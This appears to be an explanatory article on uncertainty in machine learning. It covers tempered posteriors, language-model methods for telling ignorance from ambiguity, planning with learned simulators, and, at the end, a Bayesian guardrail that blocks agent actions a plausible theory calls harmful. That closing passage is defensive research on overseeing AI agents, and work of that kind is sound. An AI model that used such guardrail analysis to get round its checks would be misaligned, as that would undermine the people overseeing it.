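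A good stand-in is hard to find because it has to resemble the truth more than the existing theories do, which comes close to already having the missing theory. For photographs, a stand-in that treats every grid of pixels as equally likely would give real images a far lower probability than even a poor image model does, so the reserve would shrink towards zero even though the image model was still wrong.

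Some methods keep the same theories but make the learner update more cautiously. Tempering does this by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. This is the opposite of sharpening the posterior, which worked well in some Bayesian networks. With w = 0.1, a hundred tosses count as ten, and the odds for theory A are 7.6 to one instead of 640 million to one. But after a thousand tosses the odds are 640 million to one again, so a fixed w only delays the false certainty. Tempering is better at correcting the width of the posterior. In the example of the 100 measurements, w = 1/4 gives exactly the right standard deviation, though Jewson points out that one w can't generally do this for several parameters at once. Grünwald and van Ommen choose w from the data. In the 2014 version of their paper, this did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

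*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) applies the caution when the decision is made, using a separate parameter for how much a person fears that all the theories are wrong. For the coin, someone might allow for an error of 0.1 in any theory's probability. Under theory A, the risk of tails would then be up to 50%, which is the correct value. An allowance of 0.05 would have been too small, and the model provides no way to choose between the two.

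In a posterior predictive check, the learner simulates data from its fitted model and someone compares them with the real data, without having to guess an alternative theory. Under theory A, 100 tosses produce about 60 heads on average, and 50 or fewer only 2.7% of the time. The chance of 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses is about one in ten billion. The check is slower than the posterior, which already put nearly all its probability on theory A after 100 tosses, because evidence against B builds up ten times as fast as evidence against A. For the straight line fitted to the sine wave, the warning signs are lopsided errors and bands that contain too few of the points.

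Whether a check finds an error depends on what it compares. If a learner models the alternating coin as fair, counting heads would never reveal the error, but counting runs would reveal it almost at once. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that tests can show that a model is misspecified but never that it is well specified. It also questions the common belief that a model that passes the tests must be close enough to the truth for its conclusions to be useful.

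## Can language models separate ignorance from ambiguity?

The learners discussed so far predict a number or choose from a fixed list of outcomes. A language model answers in free text, so its answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. It may word the same answer differently, the question may have several right answers, or the question may be ambiguous.

Suppose a model gets three questions (the cinema is invented):

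| Question | Why the answers vary | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| In what year did a certain village's cinema open? | The answer is 1921, but the model never learned it | Look it up, or admit to not knowing |
| In what year did *King Kong* come out? | The user could mean the Hollywood film of 1933, 1976 or 2005 | Ask which film |
| Name a year in which Hollywood released a film called *King Kong* | All three years are right | Give any of them |

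Suppose also that the model divides its probability equally between three years for each question (1912, 1921 and 1934 for the cinema). The entropy is then log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in all three cases. Researchers usually call the uncertainty epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the other two.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Differences in wording are the easiest to remove. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings of words. It has three steps:

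1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

In one of their examples, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

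Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model runs with a different random seed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The grouping can go wrong, for example by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a variant that groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meanings.

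Semantic entropy doesn't separate ignorance from ambiguity. It is 1.58 bits for all three example questions, because 1933 and 1976 are different answers. It also misses consistent errors. If the model had learned from a mistaken web page that the cinema opened in 1912, it would give that year every time, and the entropy would be zero.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, took the ensemble formula and swapped its two parts. They had first tried an ensemble made by giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples, but its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were almost the same for ambiguous and clear questions. So they kept the model fixed and varied the question. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "the 1976 film", and the original model answers each clarified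 question. Then

total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy after clarification

Disagreement estimates ignorance in a deep ensemble, but here it estimates ambiguity, and the entropy that remains after clarification estimates ignorance. For the *King Kong* question, a model that has learned all three dates gives a different, certain answer to each clarification, so all 1.58 bits count as ambiguity. Clarifying the cinema question doesn't change the model's predictions, so all 1.58 bits count as ignorance. The third question needs no clarification either, so the method would wrongly attribute its 1.58 bits to ignorance too. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that treating the remaining entropy as ignorance assumes that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

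The method can also make an ambiguous question look clear when the model lacks knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) objects that the answers depend on what the model knows. A model that knows only about the 2005 film might answer "2005" to every clarification, and the ambiguity would disappear from the estimate. The opposite error occurs if the model responds differently to two clarifications with the same meaning. If it answers 1912 for "opened to the public" and 1934 for "first opened its doors", the formula gives 1 bit of ambiguity for a clear question.

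Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. They generate clarifications, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. They tested how often an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one, including with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Type of question | Model's own report of ambiguity | Comparing answers | Comparing meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 72.0% | 71.5% |
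| About a picture | 51.7% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| To turn into a database query | 58.2% | 56.5% | 61.4% |

Comparing meanings did as well or better and took much less compute. For database queries, it used an average of 186 output tokens per question instead of 5,073. But none of these scores is high, since guessing would score 50%. The method also treats a question as ambiguous even when every reading has the same answer, and it doesn't estimate ignorance.

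### Repeating an answer and probing the model

Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, feeds the model an earlier answer and checks whether it changes the next one. Suppose we add to the prompt for the cinema question that another answer was 1912. A model that is guessing might raise its probability for 1912 from 33% to 80%. A model asked for the year of any *King Kong* film has no reason to favour 1933 just because the prompt includes it. The test toss of the factory coin and training on paired answers rely on the same reasoning, but here nobody has trained the model to use the first answer correctly. It may copy a false answer from the prompt even when it would have answered correctly without it.

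Ambiguous wording confuses this method. If an earlier answer to "In what year did *King Kong* come out?" was 1933, that is a clue to which film the user means, so even a perfectly informed model could reasonably change its prediction. In the ideal case, the methods would give these results:

| Question | Semantic entropy | Disagreement between clarifications | Does repeating an answer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
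| Village cinema | 1.58 bits | 0 | Yes |
| *King Kong*, film unspecified | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | Probably |
| Any *King Kong* year | 1.58 bits | 0 | No |

Clarification and repetition could together distinguish all three questions, although neither can do so alone.

Another approach uses the model's internal activations. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues ran a small and a much larger language model on the same text. For each token, or piece of a word, that the small model was uncertain about, they recorded whether the larger model was confident. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's activations, to predict this. The probe was accurate and also worked on kinds of text that it had not seen in training, so the small model's activations contain some information about which of its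 uncertainties a larger model would resolve. However, the larger model is only a stand-in for the truth. If it is also uncertain about when the cinema opened, the training labels treat the date as inherently unpredictable.

### What happens when several answers are right

Most tests of these methods use questions with a single right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (*The Illusion of Certainty*, 2025) showed how much this matters. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution over answers from the true distribution, which is the regret under log loss. Measuring it requires known answer distributions, so they added these to two existing datasets, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553 questions).

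They based the distributions on how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia, as a substitute for the models' unpublished training data. For each question, they searched for passages containing both its keywords and a candidate answer, then used another model to check that the passage stated the fact. For a question about naming one essential component of the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35%, 36% and 28%. Counts from other large text collections gave similar distributions.

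Tomov and colleagues tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each score is the fraction of question pairs in which the question with the higher estimate also had the higher epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one right answer per question.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
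| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Disagreement among models was the most consistent estimator on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA. Iterative prompting also failed on MAQA, although it was designed for questions with several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimators tended to give higher scores to questions with lower epistemic uncertainty.

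When a question has only one right answer, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model spreads its probability evenly over three years, the right year can't have more than a third, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.58 bits. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely, provided the model's average loss is low. For example, a model that puts 97% on a wrong year has a loss of at least 5 bits, and if its average loss is 0.25 bits, this can happen on at most about 5% of questions. Disagreement among models never exceeds the entropy of their average prediction, so high disagreement also guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

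These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several right answers. An even spread over the three *King Kong* years has an entropy of 1.58 bits and may match the true distribution exactly. Three models that each put all their probability on a different year disagree as much as possible, yet their average is also exactly right.

The result is strong evidence that entropy and disagreement cannot measure this kind of epistemic uncertainty, but the definition is debatable. Suppose a model answers "oxygen" 98% of the time and gives the other right answers, "heat" and "fuel", 1% each. It almost never makes a mistake, but its divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is 3.2 bits. Another model gives each right answer 20% and a false one 40%, and its divergence is only 0.7 bits. The definition therefore assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the model that favours one right answer than to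 the model that is wrong 40% of the time. Tomov and colleagues also concede that nobody has shown that language models would reproduce Wikipedia's frequencies if they had unlimited data.

### Errors in opposite directions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this problem by counting any valid answer as correct. They made 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several right answers, and one missing information needed to answer it. For the third kind, only a request for clarification counted as correct. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored how well each measure could be used to choose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

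| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every measure did worse in both harder settings, but semantic entropy stayed well above chance. The collapse that Tomov and colleagues found is therefore partly due to their harder target. Semantic entropy can still be of some use to someone who only wants to avoid false answers.

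The two harder settings produced opposite errors. The models looked too uncertain when a question had several right answers, because they divided their probability among those answers. They looked too certain when the wording was ambiguous, because they almost never asked for clarification and often answered the same reading every time. In the *King Kong* example, such a model would always answer "2005", and its semantic entropy would be zero instead of 1.58 bits. Lowering the threshold for rejecting answers would catch more ambiguous questions but would also reject more good answers to questions like the third one.

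Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Gradients instead of repeated answers

The gradient method of Grünefeld and colleagues avoids the slow step of sampling many answers. For an answer with many tokens, it estimates epistemic uncertainty from the gradient of the average token probability, and aleatoric uncertainty as the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens, where p is a token's probability. In their tests, it was 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample alternative answers.

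They tested whether the estimates could predict wrong answers from four language models. In one comparison method, P(True), the model is shown its own answer and some alternatives, then asked whether its answer is true.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gradient method, epistemic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Gradient method, aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
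| Gradient method, both | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate was best on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but the epistemic estimate was close to chance on TriviaQA's factual questions, where ignorance should matter most. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can get a fact wrong even when small changes to its weights would barely affect its answer. Semantic entropy also did much worse on TriviaQA than in Tomov and colleagues' tests, which shows how much these scores depend on the models and on how researchers judge the answers.

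The experiment doesn't test whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If each year were a single token with a probability of one third, p(1 − p) would be 0.22 for both the cinema and *King Kong*. The epistemic estimate has no known scale, so we can't use it to tell which kind of uncertainty is larger. Calibrating on other models doesn't help either, since a classifier trained on the estimates from three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth.

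### What a stated confidence reveals

A user can also ask a model how confident it is. On questions with a single right answer, this worked much better for GPT-4.1, the most capable model that Goloburda and colleagues tested. Its stated confidence scored 0.855, compared with 0.427 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When several answers were right, GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive with the other measures, but a larger Llama model's stated confidence performed far worse than it had on single-answer questions.

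In *ProbabilityBench*, a stricter test of newer models, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial memos about company debt, paper submissions and suspected leaks by an AI system. They generated the outcomes and hid some of the relevant facts, so they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. For one company, the probability of default was 12.3%. Each model saw 25 memos with known outcomes before estimating the probabilities for new ones. Of the 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for paper submissions, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest for the other two subjects.

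As with the 0.5 from LawZero's Predictor, a reader can't tell how a model arrived at a probability from the number alone, even when it is exactly right. If 12% of all the companies default, a model that has learned nothing from the memos can give this company a 12% chance of default, and so can a model that has learned how debt and cash flow affect the risk. Dai and colleagues can tell the two models apart because they know the right probability for every memo, but an ordinary user can't.

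For the example questions, a model could truthfully state a 33% chance that 1921 is the right year for the cinema and a 33% chance that 1933 is the year the *King Kong* user wants. These percentages are a reason to distrust both answers, but they don't show what would improve them. Asking the model directly whether the question is ambiguous gives some of that information, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's reports were less reliable than comparing the meanings of its clarifications.

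### Asking instead of reporting two numbers

Kirchhof and colleagues argued in 2025 that the categories of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty lose their meaning when a system can talk with its user. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) takes up this argument and replaces the two categories with three sources of uncertainty: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. Naming the sources is useful because each suggests a response.

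Suppose a wrong answer costs $1, a clarifying question costs the user $0.10 in time, and a web search costs $0.20 and would find the cinema's opening date. The expected costs are:

| Question | Answer now | Ask, then answer | Search, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village cinema | $0.67 | $0.77 | $0.20 |
| *King Kong*, film unspecified | $0.67 | $0.10 | $0.87 |
| Any *King Kong* year | $0 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

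The best action is different in each row, although the entropy is the same. A pair of aleatoric and epistemic scores would distinguish the first row from the others, but not the second from the third. (For *King Kong*, the cheapest response may be to list the three films with their dates, but that becomes impractical when a question has dozens of readings.)

A system still has to estimate ambiguity to decide when to ask for clarification. When Nahum and colleagues used their scores to make this decision, comparing meanings gave the most accurate final answers, but only by a modest margin. Estimating ambiguity can also help predict errors when a system cannot ask. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that combining uncertainty measures with an ambiguity signal predicted errors on TriviaQA with a score of up to 0.904, although training the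 ambiguity detector required labelled examples.

The case for asking a clarifying question is strongest when a wrong guess is dangerous. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) covers medical questions, where patients may leave out something that changes the answer, and calls for detecting ambiguity quickly enough for a live conversation. Asking first also makes the remaining uncertainty easier to measure. Once the user has said "the 1976 one", the question has a single right answer, and semantic entropy is much better at showing whether the model knows it.

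## Exploring and planning with learned simulators

A robot usually has to find out what its actions do by trying them. To avoid trying everything, it can use a learned simulator, or dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. For a wheeled robot, the state might be its position and speed, and the action might be the power sent to each wheel. A planner can feed each predicted state back into the model to produce an imagined trajectory, which lets it compare thousands of action sequences before the robot moves.

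The simulator needs to represent both kinds of uncertainty. On a bumpy floor, the same push has different results each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. If the robot has never driven on carpet, its predictions there involve epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about which model of the dynamics is right. A planner that ignores noise chooses plans that work only if nothing goes wrong, and one that ignores epistemic uncertainty may choose plans based on predictions that no data supports.

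### Five networks and twenty trajectories

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced an influential system of this kind called PETS. It works in four steps:

1. Train five networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. For each candidate sequence of actions, simulate 20 trajectories, drawing every next state at random from one network's prediction.
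3. Score the sequence by its average reward across the trajectories, generate new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeat.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, record what happens, and plan again.

In one version of PETS, each trajectory uses the same network from start to finish. The variance among trajectories from the same network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' averages estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network predicts that a push moves a toy car 0.9 metres and another predicts 1.1 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The aleatoric variance is then 0.04 and the epistemic variance is 0.01.

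| Variance of the car's position | After 1 push | After 25 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Doubt, if each trajectory keeps its network | 0.01 | 6.25 |
| Doubt, if trajectories switch networks at random before every push | 0.01 | 0.25 |

A wrong model errs in the same direction at every push, so its errors add up, while noise partly cancels out. Switching networks at every step treats epistemic uncertainty as independent noise, the same mistake that led the analyst to underestimate the chance that all ten patients would fail to respond. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is also rough with only four trajectories per network, because each network's average still contains a quarter of the noise variance. After one push, that quarter is 0.01, as large as the epistemic variance.

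On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed one-eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two methods that don't use a learned simulator. It matched PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks tested.

Chua and colleagues also tested versions of their system with parts removed. The full system did best on every task except balancing a pole. A single network with a variance output generally came next, followed by an ensemble that predicted only means, and a single network that predicted only the mean was worst. How trajectories combined the networks' predictions made little difference. The physics engine behind these tasks is deterministic, so the variance outputs probably helped by absorbing the networks' own errors.

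PETS chooses plans by their average predicted reward and doesn't use the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its results therefore show that representing both makes the average more accurate, which fits the view that one probability is enough for a single decision. The distinction matters when the robot is collecting data or has a reason to be cautious.

### Seeking doubt and avoiding it

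Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. The numbers are invented. Noise and doubt are standard deviations, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Route | Average reward | Noise | Doubt | Total | Reward minus doubt | Reward minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Crowded lobby | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| New wing | 10.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

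A robot that explores to improve its simulator should visit the new wing, where epistemic uncertainty is highest. If it sought total uncertainty instead, it would keep returning to the lobby, where the uncertainty comes from noise, and learn nothing. A planner that cannot collect new data might subtract epistemic uncertainty from the reward and choose the lobby. If it also penalized noise, it would choose the corridor.

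*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the explorer's mistake is called the noisy-television problem because a curious agent could dwell on the unpredictability of a noisy screen. If the screen shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, each look carries 10 bits of total uncertainty, however often the agent has looked before. Once every network gives each picture the same probability of 1/1,024, the mutual information is zero. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds a case in which the agent can turn on the television with a remote control.

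Agents can avoid this trap in several ways. The 2021 paper uses a network to estimate the noise, which the agent can then discount. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* monitors learning progress, which stops on a random screen because the predictions never improve. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Plan2Explore rewards an agent for reaching states where an ensemble disagrees, which trains a simulator that adapts quickly to new goals. The agent can still be distracted if the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty includes some of the noise, as happened with some image classifiers.

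Seeking total uncertainty can work when the agent lacks a fact about the present scene. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to find objects such as a fridge in unfamiliar kitchens. Their model samples several possible futures for each plan, and the planner adds a bonus for plans whose futures vary widely. When less than half of the goal was visible at the start, the bonus raised successes from 1 of 6 to 5 of 6. When the goal was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 of 22 to 19 of 22. These samples are too small to estimate the size of either effect reliably.

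The fridge's location is a hidden state, like the patient's genetic marker, so looking around can reveal it even if the model has nothing left to learn about kitchens in general. But the bonus measures the spread of one model's predictions rather than disagreement between models, so a screen of static could also produce a bonus.

A planner with only old data has the opposite problem, because nothing corrects its simulator's mistakes before the robot acts on them. A common remedy is to plan with a penalized reward:

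penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

The planner's choice depends on λ. In the example, it chooses the lobby when λ = 1 and the new wing when λ is below about 0.17. *IPD* (2026) plans from previously collected data with an ensemble that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues gave noise and doubt separate weights. At each step, their planner adds to the expected cost

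√(β² × variance due to doubt + γ² × variance due to noise)

They also explained that the doubt term protects against errors in the simulator's predicted cost. If the true system is equivalent to a random draw from the posterior, the variance due to doubt equals the expected squared difference between the predicted cost and the true system's average cost.

The method was tested on data from controllers that had explored little. On a simulated industrial plant, penalizing neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty led to high costs and large gaps between predictions and outcomes. Penalizing only epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off between cost and prediction error, and adding a penalty on aleatoric uncertainty made it worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came from a heavy penalty on aleatoric uncertainty, because turbulence strongly affected the average cost. A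 single penalty on total uncertainty could not have weighted the two kinds differently for each system.

### Choosing an experiment

Houlsby and colleagues' BALD method chooses the experiment whose outcome has the highest mutual information with the model's parameters. In a learned simulator, this experiment may not be where data are scarcest. Depeweg and colleagues used a simulated world in which an agent that crosses one edge returns to the opposite side. Data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, beside that edge, because the motion there is harder to learn.

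BALD's weakness is that it values all knowledge about the theory equally, whether or not the robot will ever use it. Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) called expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

BALD = information that the outcome gives about the theory

EPIG = information that the outcome gives about a future outcome, averaged over the situations the robot expects to face

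Suppose the delivery robot can run one test. It could press a button in a basement lift. The button always sends the lift in the same direction, which is equally likely to be up or down. Or the robot could push off once on its usual route, where the floor is equally likely to be slippery or dry. The robot skids 90% of the time on a slippery floor and 10% on a dry one.

| Test | BALD (bits) | EPIG, lift never used | EPIG, lift used for 10% of tasks |
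|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lift button | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Push off on the usual floor | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.288 |

BALD selects the lift even if the robot will never use it, whereas EPIG selects the floor unless the lift accounts for more than about 24% of future tasks. Bickford Smith and colleagues reported that EPIG led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models. BALD remains a reasonable choice for a robot whose future tasks are unknown.

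### Errors that grow while doubt shrinks

Many newer simulators compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how that list will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is still a warning sign of prediction error in Dreamer, a widely used family of such models. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, used the model to generate imagined trajectories of 50 steps, and ran the same actions in the real environment to measure the error.

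When a trajectory started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement between the networks began high and soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the robot's predicted body position kept growing. Disagreement stayed low from familiar states, even as the error grew. Berger and colleagues found evidence that imagined trajectories drift towards states that were common in training. The networks make similar predictions from those states, but the real robot is in a different state. The simulator also consistently predicted higher rewards than the robot received, perhaps because the familiar states came from successful behaviour.

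Part of the problem is that disagreement between these networks is measured over a single step. In the toy car example, the epistemic variance for one push is 0.01 at both the first and the twenty-fifth push, but by the twenty-fifth the epistemic variance of the car's position is 6.25. Disagreement may be a better warning of error in a simulator that works directly with positions and speeds. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, such a model became unstable far from its data, and its disagreement was also high there.

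*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared disagreement among five latent models, trained from different starting weights, with their prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of a trained controller but only 0.03 for random actions, where a warning would be most useful. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly. But when Vakalis applied the combined score to two other types of model, it did worse than disagreement alone, with correlations of 0.756 against 0.776 and 0.388 against 0.417.

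### Plans that exploit mistakes

Planning makes a simulator's errors more dangerous because the search tends to select plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, and one network's ratings of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest rating is overrated by about 2.9 on average. Averaging the ratings of five networks with independent errors reduces the overrating to about 1.3. If all five networks make the same errors, neither averaging their ratings nor penalizing disagreement between them helps.

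In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. As the planner revised its plan over many rounds, the predicted cost kept falling. But the share of plans that worked in the real environment peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did by round 20.

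They traced the problem to the training data, where the agent moved two units in the images for every unit in the recorded positions. As a result, the simulator predicted that actions would move the agent only half as far as they did. The table shows how several remedies affected the plan's success after 30 rounds.

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
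| Check that the predicted movement matches the planned actions | 76% |
| Retrain the simulator on corrected positions | 82% |

Disagreement therefore exposed some of the bad plans. Tian and colleagues did not measure whether the predictors agreed on the plans that still failed, but networks trained on the same faulty records could easily share an error. Their own remedy, the check in the third row, instead uses a small network to estimate the total action needed to get from each predicted state to the next. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions do not add up to that total.

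Frequent replanning also limits the damage. When each search ran for only ten rounds and the planner made a second plan after the first, the ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 89% with the check.

### Confidence in imagined video

Some simulators generate video of what a robot's camera would show. These models can have billions of parameters, so training several is very expensive. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) offers a way to split a text-to-video model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but its estimate covers the whole video and doesn't identify which parts of the scene are unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score the reliability of each eight-frame piece of generated video, so that errors are less likely to mislead a robot learning from it.

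*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence for each small patch of each video frame. It adds a network that uses the video model's internal features to predict the probability that a patch will be close enough to the real video. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.07 on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and about 0.10 in 50 real-world trials with unfamiliar objects, lighting or other changes.

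Confidence scores can be well calibrated without showing which patches are wrong, for example if every patch gets the same average confidence. On DROID, the correlation between confidence and the size of the error was in the right direction but weak, at −0.15. Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same model and measured how much they varied. In that comparison, the variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than their own method's −0.36.

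They did not test whether the confidence estimates help a robot choose better actions. The estimates also combine random noise with the model's lack of knowledge, so a patch showing a tossed coin could get the same low confidence as one showing an unfamiliar toy, although only the toy would be worth exploring.

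## Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

A planner that subtracts a penalty for disagreement will still choose a dangerous plan if the predicted reward is high enough. A guardrail is stricter because it uses only the probability of harm. Ideally it would use the probability under the true theory, but nobody knows which theory is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, later in the proceedings of a 2025 conference) proposes using the probability under a cautious but still plausible theory, and proves that under certain conditions the true probability of harm is no higher.

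Bengio, Cohen and colleagues start from a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten experts put the risk of an action at 2% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 7.8%, which is far too low if the tenth expert is right. The highest estimate can't be too low, because one of the ten is correct. But real theories are not equally plausible, and some far-fetched theory predicts disaster for almost any action. The guardrail must therefore use each theory's posterior probability as well as its prediction.

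### Three rules for one action

In this example, a guardrail has a limit of 0.1 on the probability of harm, and there are two theories. Under theory A, which has a posterior probability of 0.9, the probability of harm is 0.02. Under theory B, which has a posterior probability of 0.1, it is 0.6.

- **Averaging** gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078, so the action passes.
- **The product rule** finds the theory with the highest posterior times harm, then uses that theory's harm probability. The products are 0.018 for A and 0.06 for B, so the rule uses B's 0.6 and blocks the action.
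- **The set rule** keeps every theory whose posterior is above a cut-off and uses the highest harm probability among them. With any cut-off up to 0.1, that is also 0.6.

Now suppose that a single theory puts the probability of harm at 0.078. All three rules then allow the action.

| Case | Average | Product and set rules | Noise (bits) | Doubt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two theories, 2% and 60% | 0.078, allow | 0.6, block | 0.224 | 0.171 |
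| One theory, 7.8% | 0.078, allow | 0.078, allow | 0.395 | 0 |

As with the ten patients, doubt about the theory makes harmful outcomes more likely to occur together. Over ten similar actions, the chance of five or more harmful outcomes is 0.05% with the single theory and 8.3% with the two theories.

### The bound for independent data

The product rule has a guarantee if the observations are independent draws from the true theory. Once there are enough data,

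P(harm | x, true theory, D) ≤ P(harm | x, T̃, D)

where x is the action and its context, and T̃ is the theory with the highest value of P(T | D) × P(harm | x, T, D).

With independent data, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. From then on, another theory can have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only if it assigns harm a higher probability than the true theory does. This argument requires a countable set of distinct theories and a prior above zero for the true one. It does not establish how much data is enough, so an engineer can't tell whether the guarantee holds yet.

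Oddly, the product rule also lets an unlikely theory block an action more easily when the leading theory assigns the action a lower risk. In the example, theory B can block the action if its posterior is above about 3%. If theory A put the risk at 0.02% instead of 2%, that threshold would fall to about 0.03%. If A put the risk at exactly zero, a posterior of one in a billion for B would be enough, because any positive product is greater than zero.

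### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its past actions. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 50% and differ only about the first observation, which is certain to be a 1 under the false theory and has a 5% chance of being a 1 under the true one. If a 1 comes up, the true theory's probability falls to 4.8% and stays there, because the two theories make the same predictions about every later observation.

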